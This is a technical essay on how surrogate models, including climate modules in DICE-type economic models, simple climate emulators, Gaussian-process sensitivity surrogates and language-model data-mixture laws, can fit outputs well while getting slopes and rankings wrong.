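| Golosov and colleagues | No delay, by assumption |
| DICE 2013 | 55 |
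| PAGE | 68 |
| Gerlagh and Liski | 75 |
| Lemoine and Rudik | 92 |
| FUND | 128 |
| DICE 2016 | 180 |

In the climate-science models, the temperature rises within a decade of the emission and then stays almost flat. In an earlier draft, Dietz and colleagues explain that two slow processes nearly cancel. The oceans take up heat, which delays the warming, while the oceans and land remove the added carbon dioxide, which reduces it. The same mixing of surface and deep water probably drives both. Most of the economic models show the warming late because their temperature equations respond too slowly. The faster part of the temperature response has a half-life of 25 years in DICE 2016, compared with 3 years in the formula that best fits the climate-science models.

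A second test, of the carbon cycle, held emissions at their 2015 level and tracked how much carbon dioxide the oceans and land absorbed each year as the atmospheric concentration rose. It compared the economic models with FAIR, a simple model built to reproduce the behaviour of full climate models. In FAIR, yearly absorption falls, partly because warmer and more acidic oceans take up less, but it rises in every economic model except FUND. A model with this error underestimates the long-run warming from an extra tonne of carbon.

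### How a late response changes the carbon price

To isolate the effect of the delay, Dietz and colleagues attached three climate modules to the DICE economy. One responded as quickly as the climate-science models, and the other two reached similar long-run warming much later. They then calculated the optimal carbon price for 2020 at DICE's standard discount rate, initially about 5.1%, and at a lower rate of about 3.5%.

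| Years from pulse to peak warming | Price per tonne, standard rate | Price per tonne, lower rate | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 10 | $26.97 | $40.45 | 50% |
| 56 | $23.02 | $36.59 | 59% |
| 112 | $17.88 | $30.07 | 68% |

The longest delay cuts the price by a third at the standard discount rate. It also makes the price depend more on the discount rate, because the damage comes later. Leaving out the weakening of carbon absorption also lowers the price, from $29.68 to $26.97 in 2020 and from $242 to $198 in 2100.

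DICE 2016 gives a carbon price of $36.72, compared with $29.68 when using FAIR's carbon cycle and a fast temperature response. DICE 2016 has both flaws, which should make its price too low, but it also overestimates long-run warming, and this raises the price by more than the delay in warming lowers it.

Together, these two errors can give the right level but the wrong sensitivity. Suppose an extra tonne really causes $1 of damage a year forever, starting in year 10, but a surrogate predicts $4.48 a year forever, starting in year 60. With continuous discounting at rate r, damage of s dollars a year from year D onwards has a present value of s·e^(−rD)/r.

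| Discount rate | True social cost | Surrogate's social cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | $17 | $10 |
| 3% | $25 | $25 |
| 2% | $41 | $67 |

The surrogate matches the true cost at a discount rate of 3%, but lowering the rate to 2% raises the true cost by 66% and the surrogate's by 173%. Comparing the two only at 3% cannot reveal this difference.

### Recalibrating DICE-2016

Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, found this pattern in DICE-2016 itself. They ran four standard climate-science tests on its climate module, using results from CMIP5, a coordinated set of experiments by the world's climate-modelling groups.

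| Test | What it checks | Result for DICE-2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon | Carbon cycle | Too much stays in the air |
| Sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide | Temperature equations | Slower to warm than any CMIP5 model |
| Carbon dioxide rising 1% a year | Temperature under gradual change | Within the CMIP5 range |
| Historical period and four future scenarios | Whole module | Mostly within the range, but too warm under strong emissions cuts |

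DICE-2016 fails the two abrupt tests and largely passes the two gradual ones. Its temperature equations have response times of about 40 and 219 years, compared with 4 and 249 for the average CMIP5 model. The slow response is obvious after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide but hardly noticeable when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, because the temperature then lags only a little. When the input is emissions, the excess carbon dioxide in the air pushes the temperature up while the slow response holds it down. A researcher who checked only the temperature path in a typical scenario would probably have approved the module.

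Folini and colleagues kept the equations and changed the parameters. They calibrated the carbon cycle with the pulse test and the temperature equations with the quadrupling test, then used the gradual tests to check the result. The new version, CDICE, passes all four tests. They present this as a correction to Dietz and colleagues, who they say wanted the module replaced. But the 2020 version of Dietz and colleagues' paper recommends either recalibrating or replacing it, so the two groups disagree less than Folini and colleagues suggest.

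With DICE-2016's own economic assumptions, the old and new modules give similar values for the social cost of carbon, but they respond differently to changes in the discount rate. In a simpler calculation with a fixed path of high emissions, the two agree closely at a yearly discount factor of about 0.97. At 0.96 the old module's social cost is about 20% lower than the new one's, and at 0.99 it is about 30% higher. The factor by which the social cost rises between 0.96 and 0.99 is therefore about 1.6 times as large in the old module as in the new one (1.3/0.8). As in the example above, the two curves have similar levels near the point where they cross but different slopes.

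Economists have argued for decades about how to discount climate damage, and many have used DICE to show how much the choice matters. Part of the effect they measured came from the timing error in the climate module. The error also exaggerates the effect of another disputed assumption, how willing people are to shift consumption between years. The social cost of carbon in DICE-2016 varied by more than 50% across the values that Folini and colleagues tried for this willingness.

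The levels also agree only approximately. Dietz and colleagues, using a different benchmark, found a gap of about a quarter ($37 against $30). The gap is much larger when the aim is to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible, with a 2020 carbon price of $143 in DICE 2016 and $48 in their benchmark.

DICE-2016 also responds incorrectly to emissions cuts. With no climate policy, its warming stays within the CMIP5 range. Under the policy that DICE-2016 calculates to be optimal, warming eventually exceeds 4°C and leaves the range, whereas in CDICE it levels off at about 3°C. If all industrial emissions stopped at once, CDICE would keep warming below 1.7°C, while DICE-2016 would still pass 2°C. A government that used DICE-2016 to decide whether the 2°C target was within reach would have wrongly concluded that it was not, and checking the module's baseline would not have revealed the error.

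### Errors that cancel in the historical record

Cancelling errors are also a problem in the simple models that climate scientists use. One common model has two layers, one for the air, land and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean. The IPCC relied heavily on surrogates of this kind for the temperature projections in its Sixth Assessment Report.

Jackson, Maycock and Andrews (2022), in *Errors in simple climate model emulations of past and future global temperature*, fitted a two-layer model to each of eight full climate models, using simulations of a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They then compared its predictions with the full models' simulations of the past and future. They also checked the responses to greenhouse gases and aerosols separately, using existing historical simulations that included only one or the other. Aerosols are fine particles, many of them from burning fuel,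 that on balance cool the planet.

For two of the climate models, HadGEM3-GC31-LL and IPSL-CM6A-LR, the surrogate warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases. Errors in its response to aerosols partly offset this, but its errors for these two models were still relatively large with both effects combined.

An example in which the surrogate's errors cancel completely today shows the danger. Suppose the true warming is 0.5°C per unit of heating, whether greenhouse gases add the heat or aerosols remove it, but the surrogate uses 0.6°C for greenhouse gases and 0.8°C for aerosols. By today, greenhouse gases have added 3 units and aerosols have removed 1. In a future scenario with cleaner air, greenhouse gases add 4 units and aerosols remove only 0.2.

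| | True warming | Surrogate's warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.0°C | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0°C |
| Cleaner air | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.9°C | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.24°C |

If the two effects had grown in the same 3-to-1 proportion throughout history, the surrogate would match every past year exactly, with an R² of 1. More historical data of the same kind would not help, because the two inputs would always change together. A single run with greenhouse gases alone would reveal the error.

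Tuning the surrogate to fit history more closely doesn't solve this. Jackson and colleagues adjusted two of its parameters to minimise its temperature errors from 1850 to 2014. The historical fit improved for every climate model, but the errors grew again after 2014. For HadGEM3-GC31-LL, the tuning improved the temperatures but worsened the estimate of the planet's heat balance. The two parameters could also offset each other, so many different pairs of values gave almost the same temperatures. They also tuned the surrogate to a full scenario running to 2100, then applied it to the scenario's greenhouse-gas and aerosol parts. It did worse on each part than a version tuned to that part.

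Nayak, Armour and Battisti (2025), in *Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections*, found a case where two errors still cancelled at the end of the century. They followed the IPCC's approach of fitting the surrogate to recent warming and ocean heat uptake, but used simulated records from four climate models so they could also check its projections. On average, the surrogate matched late-century warming well for three of the models. For the fourth, IPSL-CM6A-LR, its projection was about 0.4°C too low.

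One of the three successes was HadGEM3-GC31-LL. Warming in the surrogate depends on the heating F, the heat that the ocean absorbs per degree of warming, κ, and the extra heat that the planet radiates to space per degree, f:

T = F/(κ + f)

The temperature depends only on the sum of κ and f, so an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of the other. Projected warming fell by 0.19°C when Nayak and colleagues replaced the surrogate's f with the climate model's value, and rose by 0.14°C when they replaced κ instead. Correcting either error alone made a good projection worse, much as more accurate cost curves did for emIAM under a carbon budget.

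### Testing on pulses, steps and scenarios

An increasingly common remedy in this field is to calibrate and test a surrogate on abrupt changes as well as on realistic scenarios. The US National Academies recommended the pulse test for economic models in 2017. Pulses and steps change one thing at a time, so errors in different parts of the module are less likely to cancel. They also show how quickly a module responds, which strongly affects the social cost of carbon.

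Abrupt tests are not enough on their own. Jackson and colleagues found that the two-layer model fitted a quadrupling of carbon dioxide well but history badly for the climate model GFDL-ESM4, and the reverse for CNRM-CM6-1. Nayak and colleagues found that surrogates fitted to a quadrupling overshot late-century warming for three of the four climate models they compared. A quadrupling contains no information about aerosols, and the two-layer model doesn't capture how the strength of the climate's feedbacks changes over time. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance which climate models a surrogate will reproduce well, and that each surrogate needs testing on simulations not used to calibrate it.

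The size of the pulse and the climate it is released into also matter. DICE's carbon cycle is linear, so the same fraction of a pulse remains in the air whether the pulse is 100 billion tonnes or 5,000 billion. In full models, carbon dioxide leaves the air more slowly after a larger pulse, and more slowly today than in the pre-industrial climate. A module that passes one pulse test has the right slope at one point, but could still be wrong in a much warmer world.

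*Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (Eftekhari, Folini and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates new carbon cycles to both pre-industrial and present-day conditions. The simplest has three reservoirs, as in DICE (the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean). It reproduces atmospheric carbon dioxide to within about 5% over 500 years, and the resulting temperature to within about 3%. Adding a fourth reservoir of fixed capacity for plants and soil changes little.

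The results change when deforestation and other changes in land use can shrink the land's capacity to store carbon. By 2100, the atmosphere holds about 80 billion tonnes more carbon (about 6%), and the world is 0.2°C warmer. The social cost of carbon rises by up to $17 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The three-reservoir version fits its benchmarks well but cannot represent this effect because it has no land reservoir. A pulse test would not have revealed the omission, because it changes carbon dioxide emissions but not land use.

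## Ranking the drivers of the social cost of carbon through a surrogate

An economist with an accurate climate module still has to choose a discount rate, a damage function and other disputed inputs. To see which of them matter most for the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne, a researcher can vary them all at random and calculate how much of the resulting variance is due to each. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) reports that this usually takes between 10,000 and a million model evaluations. This is infeasible for many stochastic models, in which the decision-maker plans for random shocks. *Deep Uncertainty Quantification* (Scheidegger, Friedl and colleagues, 2023) estimates that solving one such model once takes the equivalent of 11 years on a laptop.

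In a paper from the same project, Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2023), in *Deep uncertainty quantification*, avoid most of this cost with two surrogates, one fitted to the other. Their model is a version of DICE with the corrected climate module of Folini and colleagues. Its decision-maker starts with a belief about the equilibrium climate sensitivity and updates it as new temperatures come in. The procedure has six steps:

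1. Choose a range for each uncertain parameter.
2. Train a neural network to solve the model for all parameter values at once. The parameters are extra inputs to the network, which learns by reducing its errors in the equations that an optimal policy must satisfy.
3. Pick some sets of parameter values, simulate the economy with the network for each, and record the social cost of carbon.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to the results.
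5. Leave out each result in turn and predict it from the others. If the errors are too large, add runs where the Gaussian process is most uncertain and fit it again.
6. Compute the sensitivity measures from the Gaussian process, which is fast enough to evaluate millions of times.

Researchers in other fields use surrogates in much the same way. In *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, Shin, Kale and Howland (2026) fitted Gaussian processes to several hundred runs of a weather model, instead of running it the roughly 100,000 times their analysis would otherwise have needed.

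The social cost of carbon is the ratio of two slopes, the welfare lost per extra tonne of carbon in the air divided by the welfare gained per extra dollar of capital. The equations in step 2 involve these slopes, so training penalises errors in them. The GCAM network's training penalised only errors in values.

### Which parameters dominate

Friedl and colleagues compute three measures. One is the Sobol index, an input's share of the output variance. Another is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides the variance into shares that add up to one. If the true values of the inputs are learned one at a time, the variance falls at each step by an amount that depends on which inputs are already known. An input's Shapley value is the share of the variance it removes, averaged over all possible orders (720 for six inputs). If y = x₁x₂ and both inputs average zero, whichever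 input is learned first removes none of the variance and the other removes all of it, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

The remaining measure is a response curve, which gives the average output at each value of one input while the others vary. Unlike the indices, it shows the direction of the effect.

| Parameter | Range | Average social cost of carbon in 2020 as it rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
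| Initial belief about climate feedback | 0.45 to 0.73 | Rises |
| Uncertainty of that belief (variance) | 0.01 to 0.04 | No change |
| Damage coefficient | 0.002 to 0.008 | Rises |
| Pure rate of time preference | 1% to 2% a year | Falls |
| Willingness to shift consumption between years | 0.5 to 0.95, or 1.05 to 2 | Rises |
| Risk aversion | 5 to 10 | No change |

According to Scheidegger, the initial belief about climate feedback, which determines the expected climate sensitivity, accounts for roughly 50–70% of the variance, and the damage coefficient accounts for 15–25%. Risk aversion adds a few percentage points, and the other two preference parameters add almost nothing. Risk aversion's small contribution is compatible with its flat response curve, because an input can affect the output through interactions that average out in the curve.

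*Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (Arandjelović, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to solve a stochastic DICE model and also traces most of the uncertainty in the 2020 social cost of carbon to climate sensitivity and damages. But none of the study's five uncertain inputs is a preference parameter, so it can't confirm that preferences matter little.

The project's own evidence on how much preferences matter is mixed. In a preliminary draft of their paper from November 2023, Friedl and colleagues name climate sensitivity and damages as the main drivers. In slides from the same day, Scheidegger and colleagues tentatively conclude that the 2020 social cost of carbon is equally sensitive to the willingness to shift consumption. This difference may be partly due to the ranges used for that parameter. The slides list a single range, from 0.5 to 2, whereas the draft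 splits it in two because the computations are unstable near 1. If a parameter's effect is linear, halving its range reduces the variance it contributes to a quarter.

The same arithmetic applies to the rate of time preference, which varies only between 1% and 2%. If it accounts for 1% of the variance, tripling the range to 0–3% would multiply its contribution by about nine and raise its share to about 8%. The ranking therefore depends on the range the researcher chooses for each input.

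### How accurate the surrogate has to be

Scheidegger gives a target for the Gaussian process but no achieved score. The target is a leave-one-out R² of at least 0.95, or a typical error below 5% of the standard deviation of the social cost of carbon. The second standard is much stricter, because a 5% error corresponds to an R² of 0.9975, while an R² of 0.95 allows a typical error of 22% of the standard deviation. Neither covers the neural network's own errors, because step 5 compares the Gaussian process with the network and not with an exact solution of the model.

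A surrogate can estimate variance shares accurately even when its slopes are badly wrong. Let y = x₁ + 0.5x₂, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, and let the surrogate add the ripple from the first section, 0.01 sin(40πx₁). The true share of x₁ is 80%, and the surrogate's is 79.98%, although its slope in x₁ has the wrong sign in places. The ripple hardly affects the share because it is tiny compared with the change in y over the inputs' whole range.

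For the same reason, a variance share doesn't measure the effect of a small change at the current setting. If y = x² for x between 0 and 1, x accounts for all the variance, but near x = 0 a small change in x has almost no effect on y. In the study by Friedl and colleagues, the standard value of the damage coefficient is 0.00236, which is 6% of the way up its range, so its share of the variance mostly reflects its effect at much higher values.

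### When the ranking can flip

Even a ranking by variance share can be wrong if the inputs are weak. Suppose the truth is

y = 10x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

where the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. The variance of y is 100 + 4 + 1 = 105, so x₂ accounts for 3.8% of it and x₃ for 1.0%. A surrogate that misses x₂ entirely, 10x₁ + x₃, has an R² of 1 − 4/105, or 0.962. It passes the 0.95 test but ranks x₃ above x₂, because the share of x₂ is smaller than the 5% of variance that the test lets a surrogate leave unexplained.

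We can also work out how good the fit must be to rule this out. The smallest error that produces a tie gives both x₂ and x₃ a coefficient of 1.5, which adds a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The order is therefore safe if R² is above 1 − 0.5/105, or 0.995. In general, two inputs with true variance shares a and b cannot trade places as long as

1 − R² < (√a − √b)²/2

If the two leading parameters have shares of 60% and 20%, near the middle of Scheidegger's ranges, their order is safe when the surrogate's R² is above 0.946, so the 0.95 target is just enough. If their shares are 50% and 25%, the R² must be above 0.979. For two minor parameters with shares of 3% and 1%, it must be above 0.997. The order of the two leading parameters is therefore fairly secure, but a surrogate that only just meets the target could easily misplace the minor ones.

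### Intervals from the Gaussian process

A Gaussian process's uncertainty about its predictions can be used to put error bars on the Sobol indices. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (Marrel, Iooss and colleagues, 2008) compares two ways of computing a first-order index. The simpler one uses only the process's average prediction, as Friedl and colleagues do. The other uses the whole process, a large family of curves that all agree with the runs so far. Marrel and colleagues draw many of these curves, compute the index for each, and use the spread of the results as an interval for the index.

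They tested the method on a standard five-input function with known sensitivity indices, using 20 to 50 runs and repeating each experiment 100 times. For inputs with large indices, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. On another function, the intervals were accurate when the surrogate's R² was above about 0.8, and still useful above 0.6.

The intervals were unreliable for indices near zero, which the method overestimates. If an input has no effect, some curves in the family still slope slightly up and others slightly down. Curves of both kinds have positive variance, so the average index is above zero.

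Marrel and colleagues also analysed a groundwater model of strontium-90 spreading from a temporary radioactive waste store in Russia. Using 300 runs of the model with 20 inputs, a selection procedure kept three inputs for the Gaussian process, which had an R² of 0.92. Those three inputs explained nearly 90% of the variance, and the intervals around their sensitivity indices barely overlapped. A surrogate built from decision trees had an R² of 0.83, and its sensitivity indices fell outside the Gaussian process's intervals.

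Selecting inputs removes the upward bias in the indices of weak inputs, but it gives the 17 inputs left out an index of exactly zero, with no interval. The intervals also depend on the Gaussian process describing the model realistically. If the model has a sharp bend that no curve in the Gaussian process's family has, the intervals can be too narrow.

### Bounds that hold for any surrogate

*Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis with statistical guarantees via floodgate* (Aufiero and Janson, 2022) uses a surrogate to compute an interval for an input's total Sobol index in the original model. The interval remains valid when the surrogate is inaccurate, but it becomes wider.

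Write y for the true output, x for the input of interest and z for all the others. The total index of x is the share of the variance that remains after the best possible prediction of y from z alone. Averaging the surrogate over x gives another prediction from z alone, g(z). It can't beat the best one, so its error gives an upper bound:

U = E[(y − g(z))²] / Var(y)

The bound is too high only to the extent that g(z) differs from the best prediction. That difference is the surrogate's error averaged over x, and averaging can't increase the mean squared error. The excess is therefore at most 1 − R², which gives a lower bound:

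L = U − (1 − R²)

The gap between the bounds is exactly the surrogate's unexplained share of the variance. Applying them to the surrogate that missed x₂ gives:

| Input | True index | Surrogate's index | Floodgate bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 95.2% | 99.0% | 95.2% to 99.0% |
| x₂ | 3.8% | 0% | 0% to 3.8% |
| x₃ | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 4.8% |

The surrogate alone estimates that x₂ has no effect. The bounds on x₂'s share include its true value, but they overlap with the bounds for x₃, so the order of the two is unresolved.

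In practice, floodgate estimates U and L from a sample of true-model runs, so it adds a margin for sampling error. The guarantee holds as the number of runs grows large. It requires independent test runs that were not used to fit the surrogate, a known distribution for the inputs, and outputs without extremely heavy tails, but it does not assume smoothness. It also covers models with random outputs if the seed, the number that fixes the random choices, is treated as an input.

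Floodgate uses the same n test runs of the true model for all d inputs, so it needs n evaluations, plus any used to train the surrogate. A standard estimate without a surrogate needs n(d + 1) evaluations.

Aufiero and Janson tested floodgate on Hymod, a small river-flow model with five inputs, using surrogates that left about 1% or 7% of the variance unexplained. With the better surrogate and 100 true-model runs, the average 95% interval for one input's sensitivity was 0.47 to 0.76. The standard method gave 0.12 to 0.76 with the same number of runs, but this comparison doesn't count the runs used to train the surrogate. In some small-sample tests, floodgate's intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, but never less than 80%.

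The test also showed the danger of relying on a surrogate alone. With the worse surrogate and a large sample, the surrogate-only method gave one input a very narrow interval around roughly twice its true index. Evaluating the surrogate more times reduced the sampling error but not the surrogate's own error, so the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

They next studied CBM-Z, a model of atmospheric chemistry with about 100 inputs, using a neural-network surrogate that left 6% of the variance in ozone unexplained. They had 80,000 existing runs but no working copy of the model, so they could use floodgate but not the standard method. For the most important input, the initial ozone level, the surrogate-only estimate converged to a value outside floodgate's interval. Most of the other inputs had indices near zero, and floodgate could show only that each accounts for at most about 6% of the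 variance, so ranking them would require a better surrogate.

Friedl and colleagues could apply floodgate quickly by treating their neural network as the true model, since simulating the economy with it takes little time. The bounds would then hold for the network's social cost of carbon. Bounds for the climate-economy model would require solving it separately at a hundred or more parameter settings, and with older methods each solution could take years on a laptop.

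## Data-mixture laws: a formula that fits the loss and coefficients that mislead

Language model developers use surrogates to choose the data mixture, the share of training text from each source, such as web pages, books or code. They often train a few models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss from the shares, and pick the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. Many studies instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a change of 0.01 in the loss changes perplexity by about 1%.

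Researchers call the fitted formula a mixture law. A widely used one comes from *Data Mixing Laws*, which Ye and colleagues released in 2024. It gives the loss on text from group i as

L_i(p) = c_i + b_i exp(−Σ_j A_ij p_j)

Here p_j is the share of group j in the training data, c_i is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A_ij describes how strongly data from group j lowers the loss on group i. The law is log-linear because the logarithm of L_i − c_i is linear in the shares.

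### The slope of a swap

The partial derivative of L_i with respect to p_j is −A_ij(L_i − c_i), but no experiment can measure it. The shares sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. If a developer moves an amount t of share from group k to group j, the sum in the exponent grows by (A_ij − A_ik)t, and the loss changes at the rate

dL_i/dt = (A_ik − A_ij)(L_i − c_i)

Suppose the loss on code is 3.0 with a floor of 2.0, and the coefficients are 3 for code and 1 for books. Moving share from books to code changes the loss at a rate of (1 − 3) × 1, or −2. Moving five percentage points should therefore lower the loss by about 0.1. The exact decrease is 0.095, because the slope flattens as the loss falls.

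The slope depends only on the difference between two coefficients, and only such differences can be learned from data. Adding a constant d to every coefficient in row i adds d to the exponent's sum, whatever the mixture, and multiplying b_i by e^d cancels it. Coefficients of 3, 1 and 2 for code, books and web text therefore give the same predictions as 0, −2 and −1 with b_i divided by about 20, even though the first set suggests that all three groups help and the second suggests that code does nothing and the other two do harm.

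*MixAtlas* (2026) fits a regression with an intercept, a coefficient for each domain and terms for pairs of domains, and interprets each single-domain coefficient as that domain's "marginal contribution". Because the domain proportions sum to 1, adding 1 to all of those coefficients and subtracting 1 from the intercept would leave every prediction unchanged. Software that returns a single set of coefficients selects it by some convention, such as keeping the coefficients small.

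Even the differences between coefficients can be uncertain when the slope is well determined. In the example, a floor of 1.0 and a coefficient difference of 1 give the same slope, −2, as a floor of 2.0 and a difference of 2. After a ten-point swap, the two versions' predicted losses still agree to within 0.01. Comparing slopes is therefore safer than comparing coefficients.

### How well the law fits

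In *Aioli* (2025, first released in 2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues were the first to clearly measure both how well such laws fit and how accurate their coefficients are. They trained 160-million-parameter models on SlimPajama, a public text collection with seven groups: ArXiv papers, books, GitHub code, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, and two sets of web pages, Common Crawl and C4. They used three pairs of groups, two sets of three, and all seven together. For each of these six settings, they trained models on between 9 and 40 mixtures and fitted the log-linear law.

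The average R² was 0.991. This seems to measure fit on the same runs used to estimate the coefficients, so it is weaker evidence than a score on new mixtures would be. But the law has few parameters relative to the number of runs, and its form rules out the small oscillations that can make a flexible surrogate's slopes inaccurate.

The score also depends a good deal on the range of mixtures. With all seven groups, R² was 0.997 and the mean squared error was about 0.002, which implies that losses had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 across the sweep. The typical error was about 0.045, which is small compared with 0.8 but about five times the improvement in loss that the study's best mixing method achieved over equal shares (about 0.009). If the errors for the seven groups were independent, averaging them would reduce the typical error to 0.017, which is still nearly twice that improvement.

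The log-linear form failed in one case. In this law, L_i − c_i never changes sign, so a swap that lowers the loss on some group at one mixture lowers it at every mixture. But when Chen and colleagues mixed Books with C4, the loss on Books fell as its share rose, then started to rise again, evidently because a model predicts books better if it has also trained on some web pages. The law therefore gets the sign of this effect wrong on one side of the reversal, and R² dropped to 0.558. The error had little effect on the choice of mixture, because the reversal happened near the edge of the range, where the average loss was high anyway. The fitted law put the best share of Books at 17.6%, and a direct search put it at 20%.

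### Where the coefficients come from

Fitting the law to a sweep requires many training runs. Cheaper methods, which adjust the mixture as a training run proceeds, get their coefficients in other ways. Chen and colleagues showed that three of them implicitly assume a linear law for each round of training,

L_i(next round) = L_i(now) − Σ_j A_ij p_j

and differ mainly in how they fill in A:

- Skill-It trains a separate model on each group alone beforehand and records how much the loss on every group falls.
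- DoReMi compares the current loss on each group with that of a reference model trained on equal shares. It assumes that data from one group has no effect on the others.
- DoGE multiplies the gradient of the loss on group i by the gradient of the loss on group j, which estimates the effect of one small training step.

The linear form also fitted well, with an average R² of 0.947. To check the coefficients, Chen and colleagues stopped each method partway through training, continued from that point with many different mixtures for 100 steps, and fitted A to the results. They compared each method's column sums, Σ_i A_ij, with the fitted ones. The column sum for group j is the total benefit of its data across all groups, and the methods shift the mixture towards groups with larger sums.

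The methods' coefficients were often far from the fitted ones. Across methods and data settings, the similarity between the two sets of coefficients explained about half of the variation in how much a method improved on equal shares (R² = 0.491, a correlation of 0.7). This R² relates the accuracy of the coefficients to the quality of the resulting mixtures, on at most 20 points, so it is not comparable to the 0.812 for the GCAM surrogate, which measures sensitivity fit. It is also for the linear law, while the 0.991 is for the log-linear law.

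The similarity score, which averages the cosine similarity of the column sums with their rank correlation, is also a crude measure. Suppose the true sums for two groups are 1.0 and 1.1, and a method estimates them as 1.1 and 1.0. The method will shift the mixture in the wrong direction, yet the cosine is 0.995, because the sums' common level raises it even though that level has no effect on the mixture. The rank correlation is −1, so the score is about zero. With two groups, the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so half of the score depends on whether the method got the direction right.

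DoReMi's assumption shows how a direction can go wrong. For GitHub and C4, one of the fitted matrices was

| Effect on | Of GitHub data | Of C4 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub loss | 0.119 | 0.027 |
| C4 loss | −0.010 | 0.104 |
| Sum | 0.109 | 0.131 |

C4 has the larger sum, so the next round should contain more of it. When Chen and colleagues refitted the law without the cross-effects, the entries became 0.135 for GitHub and 0.098 for C4, which favors adding GitHub instead. Leaving out the cross-effects reverses the recommendation, even though they are small, because the difference between the two sums is also small.

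The right direction may also change during training. With equal shares of the same two groups, the fitted sums favoured GitHub after 2,000 steps (0.135 against 0.098) and C4 after 4,000 (0.017 against 0.016). The second gap is small enough to be noise, but GitHub's earlier advantage had clearly disappeared. For ArXiv and Stack Exchange, the order never changed.

### Mixtures worse than equal shares

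Chen and colleagues then used each method to choose a mixture and trained a model on it. The table gives the average test perplexity for equal shares and each method's difference from it, where negative numbers are improvements. DML is the log-linear law fitted to a sweep, and grid search picks the best mixture in a sweep.

| Data | Equal shares | Grid search | DML | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
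| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.53 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | −0.41 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.19 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, Books, Stack Exchange | 35.11 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
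| All seven | 26.43 | +0.49 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

On all seven groups, DML's law has the right form, with an R² of 0.997 when fitted to 40 mixtures. Yet the mixture DML chose after ten full training runs was worse than equal shares, which need no extra runs, and worse than the best of the ten mixtures it had tried. Once b_i is absorbed into the coefficients, the law has eight unknowns for each group's loss, so ten runs leave little room to average out noise. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the budget was too small. They left DML out of the coefficient comparison because its coefficients could be wrong only through estimation error, but that error was probably large enough to explain the poor mixture.

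DML did much worse when fitted to short runs. When the whole search had to fit into half the length of one training run, its mixture for the seven groups reached a perplexity of 37.70, compared with 26.43 for equal shares. This could be because the coefficients were noisier or because the best mixture early in training isn't the best one later, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On the smaller sets of groups, DML fitted to short runs beat equal shares twice and lost three times, never by much more than one point.

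Aioli, the method Chen and colleagues propose, measures the slopes during training. In each round it trains briefly on mixtures dominated by one group at a time, records how every loss changes, solves for A, and adjusts the shares. This is close to taking finite differences inside a single run. Without extra runs, it beat equal shares in all six settings, by a modest average of 0.27 points. Starting from DML's bad seven-group mixture, it lowered perplexity from 37.70 to 25.65.

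So the log-linear form was adequate for most of these data sets, and the cheap estimates of its coefficients often were not.

### Newer laws

Later work has improved the fitting but has seldom checked the slopes. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of surrogate while preparing the data for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They dropped b_i from the log-linear law, which removes the redundancy, and recommended at least three training runs per unknown, or 24 for seven groups. With enough runs, this law predicted new mixtures better than its rivals. But adding a penalty for departing from the data's natural proportions gave a better model than using the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Minimising predicted loss alone tends to select mixtures whose loss the surrogate underestimates.

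The choice of formula matters most for groups with small shares. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a law from two ideas: groups compete for a model's limited capacity, and a model learns a group's specialised skills more reliably the more examples it sees. The second idea adds a term proportional to p_i^(−a) to the loss on group i. This term gets steeper without limit as the share approaches zero. If a is 0.5, it is 32 times as steep at a share of 1% as at 10%. The log-linear law, with a coefficient difference of 3, is only 1.3 times as steep. The two formulas could predict similar losses for most mixtures and still give very different estimates of the effect of adding the first few examples from a new group.

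Dai and Zheng tested their law on 64 existing models with a billion parameters each, trained on mixtures of 17 groups of data. On mixtures left out of the fitting, its average relative error was 1.5%, against 7.0% for the log-linear law, which has nearly four times as many parameters. The absolute errors were closer (0.034 against 0.059). They also derived a formula for the slope of the average loss and used it to search for good mixtures. It found better mixtures than the other laws did. This is indirect evidence that the slopes are accurate, but they did not compare them with measured slopes.

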